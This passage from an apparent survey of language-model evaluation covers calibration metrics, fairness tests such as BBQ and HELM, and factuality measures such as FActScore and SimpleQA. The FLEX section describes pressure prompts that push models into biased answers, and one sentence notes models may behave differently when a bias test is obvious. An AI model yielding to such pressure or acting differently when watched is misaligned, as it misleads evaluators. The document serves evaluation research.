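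The curve depends only on the order of the confidence values, so replacing 0.9 with 0.75 leaves it unchanged if the order stays the same. The replacement does make it easier to choose a threshold. If answers given a confidence of 0.9 are right only 75% of the time, a manager who accepts them expecting one in ten to be wrong will find that one in four is. The original values would work just as well if the manager set the threshold from a sample of marked answers.

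A model's confidence estimates can be useful for ranking problems even when they are far too high. Khaitan and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to attempt 87 unsolved mathematical problems. It solved 4 of the 17 (24%) to which it had given at least a 75% chance of success, and 5 of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with limited computing time could therefore use the estimates to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

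Coarse confidence values limit selective prediction, in which a system answers only the questions it is most confident about. Michael and colleagues found that models without extended reasoning gave confidence values that were multiples of 5% in 91% of their answers to one set of questions, compared with 61% for reasoning models. If 60 answers all have a confidence of 0.9, the system has no basis for picking the 30 most likely to be correct. Selective prediction also requires deciding how bad a missing answer is. Some factuality tests include this decision in the score by rewarding abstention.

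### Confidence when the questions change

Suppose the 100 questions now come from an unfamiliar subject. The model's confidence scores stay the same, but only 36 of the 60 answers at 0.9 are right and 16 of the 40 at 0.6. The gaps are now 0.3 and 0.2, so calibration error rises from 0.09 to 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.26. The Brier score rises to 0.31. AUROC hardly changes, from 0.58 to 0.60, so the confidence scores still rank the answers about as well as before.

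Accuracy fell from 69% to 52%, and calibration error rose by the same amount, 0.17. The two changes are equal whenever confidence stays fixed and no bin is underconfident. Reporting them as separate failures would then count one failure twice. Reporting average confidence next to accuracy avoids this, because it shows whether the model's confidence changed too.

An underconfident model can look better calibrated under stress. If its confidence is always 60% and its accuracy falls from 75% to 60%, its calibration error falls from 0.15 to zero.

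In real tests, a model's confidence usually moves in the same direction as its accuracy, but by too little. Han and colleagues compared GSM8K with a harder set, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, which has 2,500 expert-level academic questions. On the harder set, o3's accuracy fell from 97% to 20%, but its average confidence fell only from 84% to 55%. It went from 13 points underconfident to 35 points overconfident.

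Psychologists have documented the hard-easy effect, which is overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, in people since the 1970s. Michael and colleagues found it in 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Across all question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, but all except one small model were consistently underconfident on the easier sets.

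Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. It gives a model a person's sex and current age and asks it to guess the age at death. The model also states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the true probability, so the test does not need an answer key. The models' average stated confidence was 34.2% for the one-year range, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%.

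Michael and colleagues explain the effect by treating confidence as a noisy signal that changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. A model would then seem overconfident on any sufficiently hard test and underconfident on any sufficiently easy one, even without a general bias in either direction. Matching the difficulty of the clean and stressed questions in a robustness test therefore matters as much for calibration as for accuracy. LifeEval and Humanity's Last Exam show how calibration changes as questions get harder, so they provide weaker evidence about questions that are unfamiliar but equally hard.

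### The effect of preference training

Developers usually train a model first to predict text and then to produce responses that people prefer. The second stage, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback, could damage calibration if raters like a confident tone. Michael and colleagues mention this possibility, citing a 2023 study.

Results from other older studies are mixed. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, two studies from 2022 found that models could express calibrated confidence when prompted appropriately, one from 2023 found that stated confidence was often too high, and one from 2024 found that preference training distorted token probabilities. The models in those studies are several generations old, so the results are more useful for explaining why researchers worry about preference training than for describing current systems.

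*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises research by Xie and co-authors, who found that training a model to imitate example answers tends to leave its confidence calibrated, while training it to maximise a reward tends to make it overconfident.

The LifeEval results complicate the claim that training with rewards harms calibration. Developers train reasoning models heavily with rewards, yet the five reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six others. The two groups' answers were about equally good, scoring 54.2% and 52.8% against a maximum possible 56.8%, so better answers do not explain the difference. Working through a problem before stating a percentage may make up for whatever damage the rewards do. The kind of reward may also matter more than the training method, since a reward for a correct proof does not favour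 a confident tone the way a human rater might. Separating these explanations would require testing the same model before and after each stage of training, which outsiders can rarely do with commercial models.

### Recent models on hard questions

When Humanity's Last Exam first appeared in early 2025, the models that Scale Labs tested had accuracies below 10% and RMS calibration errors above 80%. Both figures have since improved a lot, but models with similar accuracy still differ widely in calibration. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has an accuracy of 46.4% and a calibration error of 51%, GPT-5.4 Pro has 44.3% and 38%, and a third model has 46.5% and 20%.

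A model's calibration error on this benchmark can fall without its confidence becoming a better guide to which answers are correct. Han and colleagues replaced each model's confidence with a random number between 0 and 100. For o3's answers, this gave a calibration error of 36%, close to the 34% from its own confidence. The older o1 had an error of 83% with its own confidence and 45% with random numbers. Much of o3's apparent improvement therefore came from stating lower confidence overall. A model with o3's accuracy that gave 20% confidence for every answer would have had an error close to zero.

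The selection of questions also makes models look worse. Contributors could submit a question only if several leading models answered it incorrectly, which excluded questions that those models answered confidently and correctly. The resulting errors do not estimate how overconfident a model is on the questions people normally ask, or even on hard questions in general.

Wrong answer keys add to the problem, because a model that confidently gives the right answer then counts as overconfident. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 as they stood, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. These are some of their results for the text-only questions before and after the corrections:

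| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 56% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 40% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 45% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 56% | 46% |

Each model's calibration error fell by nearly as much as its accuracy rose, as expected if its confidence had barely changed. The remaining calibration errors are large. The corrections may also favour the models somewhat, because Zhai and colleagues used leading models' answers to help find and repair faulty questions, although human experts made the final decisions.

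Benchmark errors can also make agents look worse calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. The agents they tested looked considerably better calibrated on those 26 tasks than on all 50.

ConfidenceBench avoids some of these problems by using 200 private questions that one author wrote by hand. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, with most of its confidence values either near 25% or above 80%. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

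Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the volunteer had nearly equal Brier scores, but Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and the volunteer 70.5%. If each had stated their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, their scores would have been 0.143 and 0.208. Judging each question separately cut Gemini's score by 28% and the volunteer's by about half, which suggests that the volunteer was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although one volunteer is a small sample.

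A quarter of the questions were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular street kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The better models reported 25% confidence on these but guessed correctly considerably more often. ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe this as underconfidence, but the result also suggests that some of the answers were easier to guess than intended.

Khaitan and colleagues used even harder problems. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it believed it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. For the remaining 87, the model's average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%), each with a computer-checked proof. Its calibration error was 0.513 and its Brier score was 0.351. Estimating 10.3% for every problem would have given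 a Brier score of 0.093, although nobody could have known that success rate in advance.

The AUROC of 0.714 was much better, but it is imprecise because it is based on only nine successes, some of them on closely related problems. The design also provides no evidence about the problems that the model considered hopeless, a few of which it might have solved.

A model's confidence can be uninformative even when results pooled across several models suggest otherwise. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six leading models on identifying an author's age. In five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers, but average confidence differed greatly between models. If one model always reports 95% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while another always reports 60% and is right half the time, each has an AUROC of 0.5.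 Combining 100 answers from each gives 0.74, because higher confidence now identifies answers from the more accurate model. Evaluators should therefore calculate AUROC separately for each model.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Low confidence can also be a warning that a question is unlike those on which the developer tested the model. Evaluators usually mix familiar and unfamiliar questions, flag those with low confidence and calculate an AUROC, which here is the probability that a random familiar question gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one.

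Detecting unfamiliar questions is a different task from finding wrong answers, because a model can fail on familiar questions and answer unfamiliar ones correctly. In the example of the 100 questions from an unfamiliar subject, the model gave the same confidence values as before, 60 at 0.9 and 40 at 0.6. The AUROC for detecting the new subject from confidence is therefore exactly 0.5, no better than chance, even though accuracy had fallen by 17 points.

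AUROC also does not account for how common unfamiliar questions are. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 questions are unfamiliar, and a threshold catches nine of them but also flags 10% of the familiar ones. A reviewer would receive 108 questions, only nine of them unfamiliar.

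## Fairness under stress

The measures so far pool every user's questions, so a drop in performance that mostly affects one group can disappear in the average. Evaluators look for such drops with fairness metrics, which measure three different properties. Equal performance means that a model is as accurate for one group as for another, for example on questions from native and non-native speakers of English. Counterfactual fairness means that its answer stays the same when only a group term changes, such as "he" to "she". Absence of stereotyping means, for example, that it doesn't assume the older of two people is the forgetful one. A model can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, its answers may stay the same when "he" changes to "she" even though it misreads the dialect that one group writes in.

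### Gaps and levels

If $A_g$ is a model's accuracy for group g, the two usual measures of equal performance are

$$\text{gap}=\max_g A_g-\min_g A_g,\qquad \text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_g A_g.$$

Suppose typing errors affect a model's accuracy for two equally large groups as follows, and a second model is available:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C, clean | 90% | 88% | 89% | 2 points |
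| Model C, stressed | 80% | 65% | 72.5% | 15 points |
| Model D, stressed | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

Model C's average falls by 16.5 points, but group 1 loses 10 points and group 2 loses 23. If group 2 made up a tenth of users, the average would fall by 11.3 points and group 2's loss would be even harder to notice. The gap between the groups was only 2 points before the stress, so a fairness test on clean inputs would not have revealed the problem.

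Model D has no accuracy gap between the groups, but it is less accurate than model C for both. Evaluators should therefore report each group's accuracy alongside the gap. Worst-group accuracy correctly ranks model C higher (65% versus 60%), but it doesn't measure accuracy for any other group.

HELM tested whether OPT-175B, a model from 2022, could identify toxic online comments. Its accuracy was 51.3% on comments that mentioned Black people and 50.8% on those that mentioned White people. When HELM counted only the worst result across misspellings and similar changes to each comment, accuracy fell to 8.8% and 24.3% respectively, and the gap grew from half a point to 15.5 points. However, guessing would have scored about 50% on this task, so the model was not useful for either group even before these changes.

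A large accuracy gap between groups can arise by chance when each group has few questions. If a model is 80% accurate for each of ten groups and the evaluator asks 50 questions per group, the best and worst results will typically differ by about 17 points. The evaluator needs more questions or a margin of error for each group before attributing a gap to the stress. How much a real gap matters depends on the application. *HALF* (2025) gives fairness in its most severe category of uses three times the weight of fairness in news summarization and general-purpose chatbots.

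### Changing only the group term

For counterfactual fairness, the evaluator writes each question twice, with a different group term in each version. The counterfactual change rate is the share of questions on which the answer differs:

$$\text{change rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i)\neq f(x_i')\big],$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer to question i, $x_i'$ is the same question after the swap, and the bracket counts 1 if the answers differ and 0 otherwise. As with other consistency measures, repeated runs of the original question provide the baseline. To test fairness under stress, the evaluator measures the rate again with, say, typing errors in both versions.

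The change rate does not show which group benefits. Suppose a model decides whether to invite each of 100 job applicants to an interview, and changing the name from a man's to a woman's alters ten decisions. If five changes favour each sex, men and women receive the same number of invitations. If all ten favour men, the invitation rates differ by ten percentage points. In both cases, the change rate is 10% and ten applicants' prospects depended on their name.

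HELM's fairness score combines counterfactual fairness with accuracy, using swaps of dialect words and of terms for race and gender. Under HELM's worst-case rule, a question counts as correct only if the model gets both the original and the altered version right. The software changes the correct answer to match the swap where necessary. Suppose a model is right on both versions of 70 questions out of 100, gives the same wrong answer to both versions of 20, and is right on only one version of the other ten. Its HELM fairness score is 70% and its change rate is 10%. The 20 consistent mistakes lower the HELM score but don't affect the change rate.

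Automatically swapping names or gendered words can damage a question. *Dynaboard* (2021), an earlier evaluation platform, notes that replacing "her" with "dad" breaks the grammar, and that changing a name can alter the meaning if it belongs to a well-known person or thing. Changing "mother" to "father" in a question about pregnancy would make the original answer wrong.

Swapping words is also a weak imitation of a dialect. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this, but expected their swaps to overstate the differences between groups, because the software makes every possible replacement. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) found the opposite for most of the models it tested. Accuracy generally fell further as software inserted more features of African American English, but even the version with the most features usually lowered it much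 less than human rewrites in the dialect did. A good result on HELM's dialect test could therefore hide a disadvantage for speakers of the dialect.

### Stereotyped answers in BBQ

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is the most widely used test of stereotyping. It has 58,492 multiple-choice questions covering nine categories, such as age, religion and disability. One question is about which of two book club organizers, aged 78 and 22, was forgetful. The ambiguous version gives no way to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". The clear version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names.

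Each situation also comes with the opposite question, "Who was not forgetful?" A model that names the 78-year-old both times tends to pick older people, but it isn't applying the stereotype about memory.

Let $n_p$ be the number of answers that name a person, $n_b$ the number of those that fit the stereotype, and A the accuracy on the ambiguous questions. The bias scores are

$$s_{\text{clear}}=2\,\frac{n_b}{n_p}-1,\qquad s_{\text{ambiguous}}=(1-A)\left(2\,\frac{n_b}{n_p}-1\right),$$

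and the evaluator counts $n_b$ and $n_p$ separately for each kind of question. Both scores run from −1 (every answer goes against the stereotype) to 1 (every answer fits it).

Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 ambiguous questions, picks the stereotyped person in 15, and picks the other person in 5. Three quarters of its 20 wrong answers fit the stereotype, so the score is 0.2 × (2 × 0.75 − 1), or 0.1. Subtracting the 5 from the 15 and dividing by 100 gives the same number.

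On clear questions, a perfect model scores 0, because the right answer fits the stereotype half the time. Suppose a model answers 100 of these questions. It gets all 50 right where the facts fit the stereotype, but only 40 of the 50 where the facts contradict it, and picks the stereotyped person in the other ten. Then 60 of its 100 answers fit the stereotype and its score is 0.2, which equals the difference in accuracy between the two halves (100% versus 80%). If the model had answered "unknown" to those ten questions instead, its score would have dropped to 0.11, but the difference in accuracy would still be 20 points. That difference is therefore worth reporting alongside the score.

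Parrish and colleagues stress that a score near zero does not prove a model is unbiased. Stereotyped answers about one group can cancel out answers that go against a stereotype about another, and each category covers at most a few dozen situations, all drawn from American culture. Comparing scores between studies is also risky. According to *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), some studies use the original formulas and others define their own, so a difference in reported bias may come from the formulas.

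### Pressure to give a biased answer

*FLEX* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds stress to questions from BBQ, which applies none itself, and from two similar datasets, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. It rewrites all the questions as multiple choice, with one stereotyped option, one that goes against the stereotype, and "unknown" as the right answer.

They then kept only the questions to which GPT-3.5 gave the neutral answer without any pressure. They ran each of these five times under each kind of pressure and, for each question, discarded any kind under which GPT-3.5 stayed neutral in three or more runs. If several kinds remained for a question, they picked one at random. This left 3,145 questions.

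Stress tests for fairness take three forms. Some prompts tell the model to play an unpleasant member of a social group. Others give it a goal that competes with neutrality, such as an instruction that discourages declining to answer. The rest alter the question with typos, synonyms or paraphrase, or offer only the two groups as possible answers.

Jung and colleagues tested seven other models. They calculated the attack success rate by taking only the questions that a model answered neutrally without pressure and measuring the share that it no longer answered neutrally under pressure.

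| Model | Neutral without pressure | Neutral under pressure | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.8% | 78.4% | 14.7% |
| Solar 10.7B | 76.7% | 51.9% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6% | 36.5% | 47.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.0% | 40.5% | 38.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.5% | 42.0% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 29.2% | 8.2% | 81.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.9% | 10.9% | 52.7% |

Llama 3 8B did better than Mistral 7B without pressure and worse with it, so the ordinary test would have ranked the less robust model higher. All seven models are now old, so the figures are mainly useful for judging the method.

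Selecting questions that a model passed at first makes that model's score likely to fall on a second attempt, even if pressure has no effect. Suppose GPT-3.5 had an 80% chance of answering any question neutrally, with or without pressure. Its initial score on the selected questions would be 100%, because only questions it passed were kept, but it would score about 80% on a second attempt. Keeping only the kinds of pressure under which it usually failed would lower the second score further.

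This does not directly explain the drops in the table, because Jung and colleagues excluded GPT-3.5 from the table and measured every other model's starting score on the same questions. But models tend to share weaknesses, so pressure chosen because it worked on GPT-3.5 will probably work unusually well on the other models too. Their own comparison supports this, since randomly chosen pressure succeeded less often on average. They present the higher success rate as a strength, which is reasonable for a test meant to find weaknesses, but it also means that FLEX overstates how often a typical prompt of this kind would succeed.

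The average can also hide changes in opposite directions. When GPT-4o was given competing goals, its share of neutral answers rose from 91.3% to 91.5%, yet the attack success rate was 6.4%. Of roughly 1,090 answers, about 64 stopped being neutral and about 66 became neutral. Jung and colleagues ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 1, so some of these changes would probably have happened without the competing goals.

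FLEX counts any answer other than "unknown" as a failure, including one that goes against the stereotype. A model that obeys an instruction not to decline and then picks people at random would therefore do badly on FLEX, even though its BBQ bias score would be about zero. To find out whether pressure makes a model more prejudiced or only more willing to guess, an evaluator would also have to calculate the BBQ bias score under pressure.

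### How much bias scores depend on the prompt

The layout of a prompt can change a bias score even without pressure. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran BBQ on 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It combined 11 layouts of the answer options with two output orders (answer first or reasons first) and ran each of the 22 combinations five times.

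For each model and category, the variation in scores was divided into a share from the prompt and a share from repeated runs. The prompt's median share was 55% on clear questions and 61% on ambiguous ones. With 22 prompts and five runs each, chance alone would give the prompt a share of about 19%. Both medians are well above that, but the lowest tenth of results on ambiguous questions had shares of 18% or less, no more than expected by chance.

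Even a large share of the variation can amount to a small change in the score. For GLM 4.7 Flash on questions about physical appearance, the most extreme score on clear questions was 0.122 and the one closest to zero was −0.002. Tang and colleagues report this as a 57-fold difference with a change of sign. The ratio is large mainly because −0.002 is practically zero, and the change of sign does not mean that the model switched from one prejudice to the opposite one. But a change of 0.12 could decide whether a developer considers the model acceptable, and Tang and colleagues found that models often moved through the whole range of rankings as the prompt changed.

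*BiAxisBias* (2026) compared the effect of rewording a question with that of repeating it unchanged. Across five equivalent wordings, eight models changed their choice at least once on 17.1% of the statements. With three wordings and three repeats, 10.5% of choices changed with the wording and 6.3% changed when the prompt stayed the same. More than half of the apparent sensitivity to wording would therefore have occurred without rewording. Within each model, the most and least biased wordings still differed by 5 to 14 percentage points. GPT-OSS 20B ranked first under every wording, while a Claude model ranged from third to sixth.

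*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) finds that results on gender bias depend on how the prompt frames the task and whether the prompt contains signs of a bias test. A model that behaves well when the test is obvious may behave differently when it sorts real job applications.

Tang and colleagues propose measuring behaviour in conversation instead. Two copies of a model discuss a question, one of them with an assigned identity such as "a Black physician". When the two disagree, the evaluator records how often each adopts the other's answer in the next round, and whether this depends on the identity. Using this counterfactual test in 8 million conversations, Tang and colleagues found patterns for each model that recurred on different benchmarks. The test does not establish how well those patterns predict the treatment of actual users.

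Developers' summaries of their own results can be brief. In June 2026, Anthropic described the results of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about bias as similar to those of its previous models, and it reached the same conclusion about Sonnet 5. Readers need the earlier figures to judge whether these results are good.

The bias section of OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lists one evaluation, of first-person fairness, meaning how fairly ChatGPT treats the person using it. *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* describes an earlier OpenAI study of first-person fairness, which used names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups across 66 tasks. OpenAI notes that many users never give their name and that other details may also affect the responses. An evaluator could turn the study into a robustness test by comparing how much responses vary by name on clean prompts and on misspelled ones.

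### When two kinds of fairness conflict

Some fairness measures conflict, so no model can satisfy them all at once. The best-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. ProPublica showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as White ones. Its developer correctly replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups.

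Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains why. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that belongs to the positive class (here, people who reoffend). Let V be the share of positive labels that are correct, FPR the share of negative cases that wrongly get a positive label, and FNR the share of positive cases that the program misses. Each correct positive label comes with (1 − V)/V incorrect ones on average, which leads to

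$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-V}{V}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

If positive labels are correct equally often for two groups, but the share of people who are actually positive differs, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless the positive labels are never wrong or the program never gives one. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were recorded as reoffending.

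Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities. They consider three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores for the groups' positive cases, and equal average scores for their negative cases. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and they can approximately hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

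The same mathematics applies to a language model's confidence. The positive cases are then the right answers, so a group's base rate is the model's accuracy for that group. Suppose a model under stress answers 100 questions from each of two groups, and the system accepts answers with a confidence of 0.9 and sends those with 0.4 to a person for review:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 65% |
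| Confidence 0.9 (accepted) | 80 answers, 72 right | 50 answers, 45 right |
| Confidence 0.4 (reviewed) | 20 answers, 8 right | 50 answers, 20 right |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 5 of 35 (14%) |
| Share of right answers reviewed | 8 of 80 (10%) | 20 of 65 (31%) |

The confidence is perfectly calibrated for both groups. Even so, people in group 2 wait for unnecessary reviews of correct answers three times as often as people in group 1, while the system is more likely to accept wrong answers for group 1. To bring group 2's unnecessary reviews down to 10%, the system would have to accept about 34 of that group's 50 low-confidence answers. Only 70% of the answers it accepted for group 2 would then be right, compared with 90% for group 1.

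Stress can create this conflict. If the model is equally accurate for both groups on clean questions, it can satisfy all these conditions at once. If typing errors then lower its accuracy more for one group than the other, it no longer can, and whoever runs the system has to decide whether unnecessary reviews or undetected mistakes do more harm.

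## Factuality under stress

Factuality metrics measure how often a model presents falsehoods as facts. A model can avoid some mistakes by declining to answer, so the results depend heavily on how a metric counts abstentions. The results also depend on what counts as false, because a statement can be true and still contradict the document the user supplied.

### Truth and faithfulness

Suppose a user pastes in a railway timetable and asks how long the 14:10 train takes. The train arrives at 16:45, but the timetable misprints this as 16:54. The answer "2 hours 44 minutes" is faithful to the source but false. A model that knew the real schedule could answer "2 hours 35 minutes", which is true but unsupported by the source. The first answer is appropriate in a summary of the document, but a user who has to meet the train needs the second.

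*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi et al., 2025) tests factual recall and faithfulness to a supplied document separately. Two of its four benchmarks, all from Google, measure these properties. In Parametric, the model answers factual questions from memory, while in Grounding it is given a long document and told to use nothing else. The other two benchmarks cover web search and questions about images. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on Parametric and 36.2% on Grounding, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7% and 69.9%, so a single "factuality" score would hide a large weakness in either model.

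A faithfulness metric compares a response with a source and gives either the share of the response's statements that the source supports or a single verdict on the whole response. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure word overlap between two texts. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* notes that they fail to capture factual consistency. For example, "The patient has a history of diabetes" and "The patient has no history of diabetes" contradict each other but differ by only one word. Evaluators therefore use entailment models or judge models to test whether each statement follows from the source.

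A faithful response can still mislead by leaving something out. For example, a medical summary that omits a drug allergy may contain no unsupported statements. In its review of how people rate medical summaries, *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models* lists omission and hallucination as separate criteria.

### Splitting a text into claims

A long response usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict discards a lot of information. FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives partial credit. Its inputs are a text, such as a biography that a model has written, and a trusted source, such as Wikipedia. A language model splits the text into short claims that each contain one fact. For each claim, the software retrieves relevant passages from the source, and a model decides whether they support it. The score is

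$$\text{factual precision}=\frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}.$$

One way to measure factuality is to split a text into separate claims and calculate the share that are supported. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won three Nobel Prizes" contains three claims: the place, the year and the number of prizes. She won two prizes, so the sentence scores 2/3. When people checked biographies written by the 2023 version of ChatGPT in this way, they found support for 58% of the claims.

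The score depends on the source as well as the model. A true claim that Wikipedia does not mention counts as an error, so an obscure subject can lower the score even if the model makes no mistakes. A text can also be false as a whole even if each claim in it is true. If a biography combines the careers of two people with the same name, each claim may be supported by one of their pages.

Later methods address some of these problems. SAFE, which Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches Google for evidence instead of relying on a fixed source. VeriScore, also from 2024, checks only claims that evidence could confirm, so it leaves out opinions and advice.

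If precision is the only metric, a model can score higher by making fewer claims. Suppose a model's clean biography has 20 claims, 16 of them supported, and its biography under stress has five, all supported. Precision rises from 80% to 100%, although the reader gets 11 fewer correct facts. Wei and colleagues therefore combine precision with recall, the number of supported claims divided by a target K and capped at 1. With K set to 20, recall falls from 0.8 to 0.25, and the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The evaluator has to choose K, and a lower value suits users who want short answers.

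FACTS applies a stricter rule to its image questions. A response counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing, so a long description with one error gets the same result as one with ten. One model described a mural correctly in every essential respect but gave the wrong colour for the artist's printed name, and its response failed.

### Short questions with known answers

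Grading answers to short questions with one known answer does not require splitting a text or searching for evidence. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions. A grading model receives the question, the reference answer and the tested model's response, and labels the response correct, incorrect or not attempted. The test is quick to run, but it does not show whether a model that does well on short answers also makes fewer errors in long texts.

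*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found wrong reference answers and many near-duplicates in the original SimpleQA, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and cut the set to 1,000 questions. Correcting the answers and removing ambiguous questions helped raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 58.4%. Dropping questions that all the leading models had answered correctly then lowered it to 55.6%. The final score therefore depends partly on how hard the test was meant to be.

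Some responses are difficult to grade even with an answer key. Haas and colleagues give the example of a question about how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour. The reference answer is 200, but a model answered three per minute, or 180 per hour. Repeated grades of the same response often differed in such cases, so Haas and colleagues added explicit ranges of acceptable values.

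SimpleQA Verified combines two measures of accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempts that were correct, using their harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{right}}{\text{questions}+\text{attempts}}.$$

Attempting one more question adds 1 to the denominator of the F1 score and, if the chance of a correct answer is q, adds 2q to the numerator on average. The attempt therefore raises the expected score whenever q is more than half the current score. A model with an F1 of 0.6 gains by guessing whenever it has more than a 30% chance of being right, so the metric discourages only guesses with a lower chance than that.

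### Checks that need no answer key

Many user questions have no reference answer. Evaluators can instead sample several answers to the same question and check whether they agree, on the theory that invented answers vary more than answers based on facts the model has learned.

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, compares each sentence of a response with several other responses to the same prompt. In one version, a language model judges whether each of the other responses supports the sentence, giving 0 if it does and 1 if it does not. The sentence's score is the average of these values, and a high score suggests a hallucination. For example, if a biography says that its subject was born in Vienna and 15 of 20 other responses do not support this, the score is 0.75. A true but minor detail can also get a high score because most of the other responses leave it out.

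Semantic entropy measures how widely the meanings of the answers are spread. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers and use an entailment model to group those with the same meaning. If $p_g$ is the share of answers in group g, then in its simplest form

$$\text{semantic entropy}=-\sum_g p_g\ln p_g.$$

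Suppose five answers to the train question are "2 hours 35 minutes" twice, "155 minutes", "2 h 35 min" and "2 hours 45 minutes". The first four mean the same thing, so grouping by meaning gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and an entropy of 0.50. If the evaluator treated every different wording as a different answer, the entropy would be 1.33, and a model whose answers mostly agree would look very uncertain. The result depends on the entailment model that forms the groups. If that model wrongly groups "2 hours 45 minutes" with the others, the entropy falls to zero.

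Two examples in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) show where checks based on repeated sampling work and where they struggle. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for the first author's birthday, so sampling would have exposed the fabrication. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3, although the correct answer is 1. Neither SelfCheckGPT nor semantic entropy can detect a false answer that the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit semantic entropy to detecting confabulations, which they define as false answers that vary arbitrarily from sample to sample.

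A later experiment gives an idea of how common repeated mistakes are. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and declined the question if they were not. Their published scores imply these shares of all questions:

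| Model | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check | Right, no check | Right, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 49% | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 49% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 37% | 34% |

About a third of the wrong answers passed the check for the first three models, and two thirds for Claude Opus 4.5. In some of these cases, the model may have wrongly classified two different answers as consistent. Claude Opus 4.5 had also declined about a third of the questions before the check, so its remaining errors may have been ones it was more likely to repeat. The check also removed 3 to 13 points of correct answers, a considerable loss if the user has no other source of information.

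### The denominator of a hallucination rate

Hallucination rate increase is the hallucination rate under stress minus the clean rate. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On the clean version it gets 70 right and 12 wrong, and declines 18. Under stress it gets 50 right and 20 wrong, and declines 30. The increase depends on what the evaluator divides the wrong answers by:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Clean | Stressed | Increase |
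|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 12/100 = 12% | 20/100 = 20% | 8 points |
| Questions attempted | 12/82 = 14.6% | 20/70 = 28.6% | 14 points |
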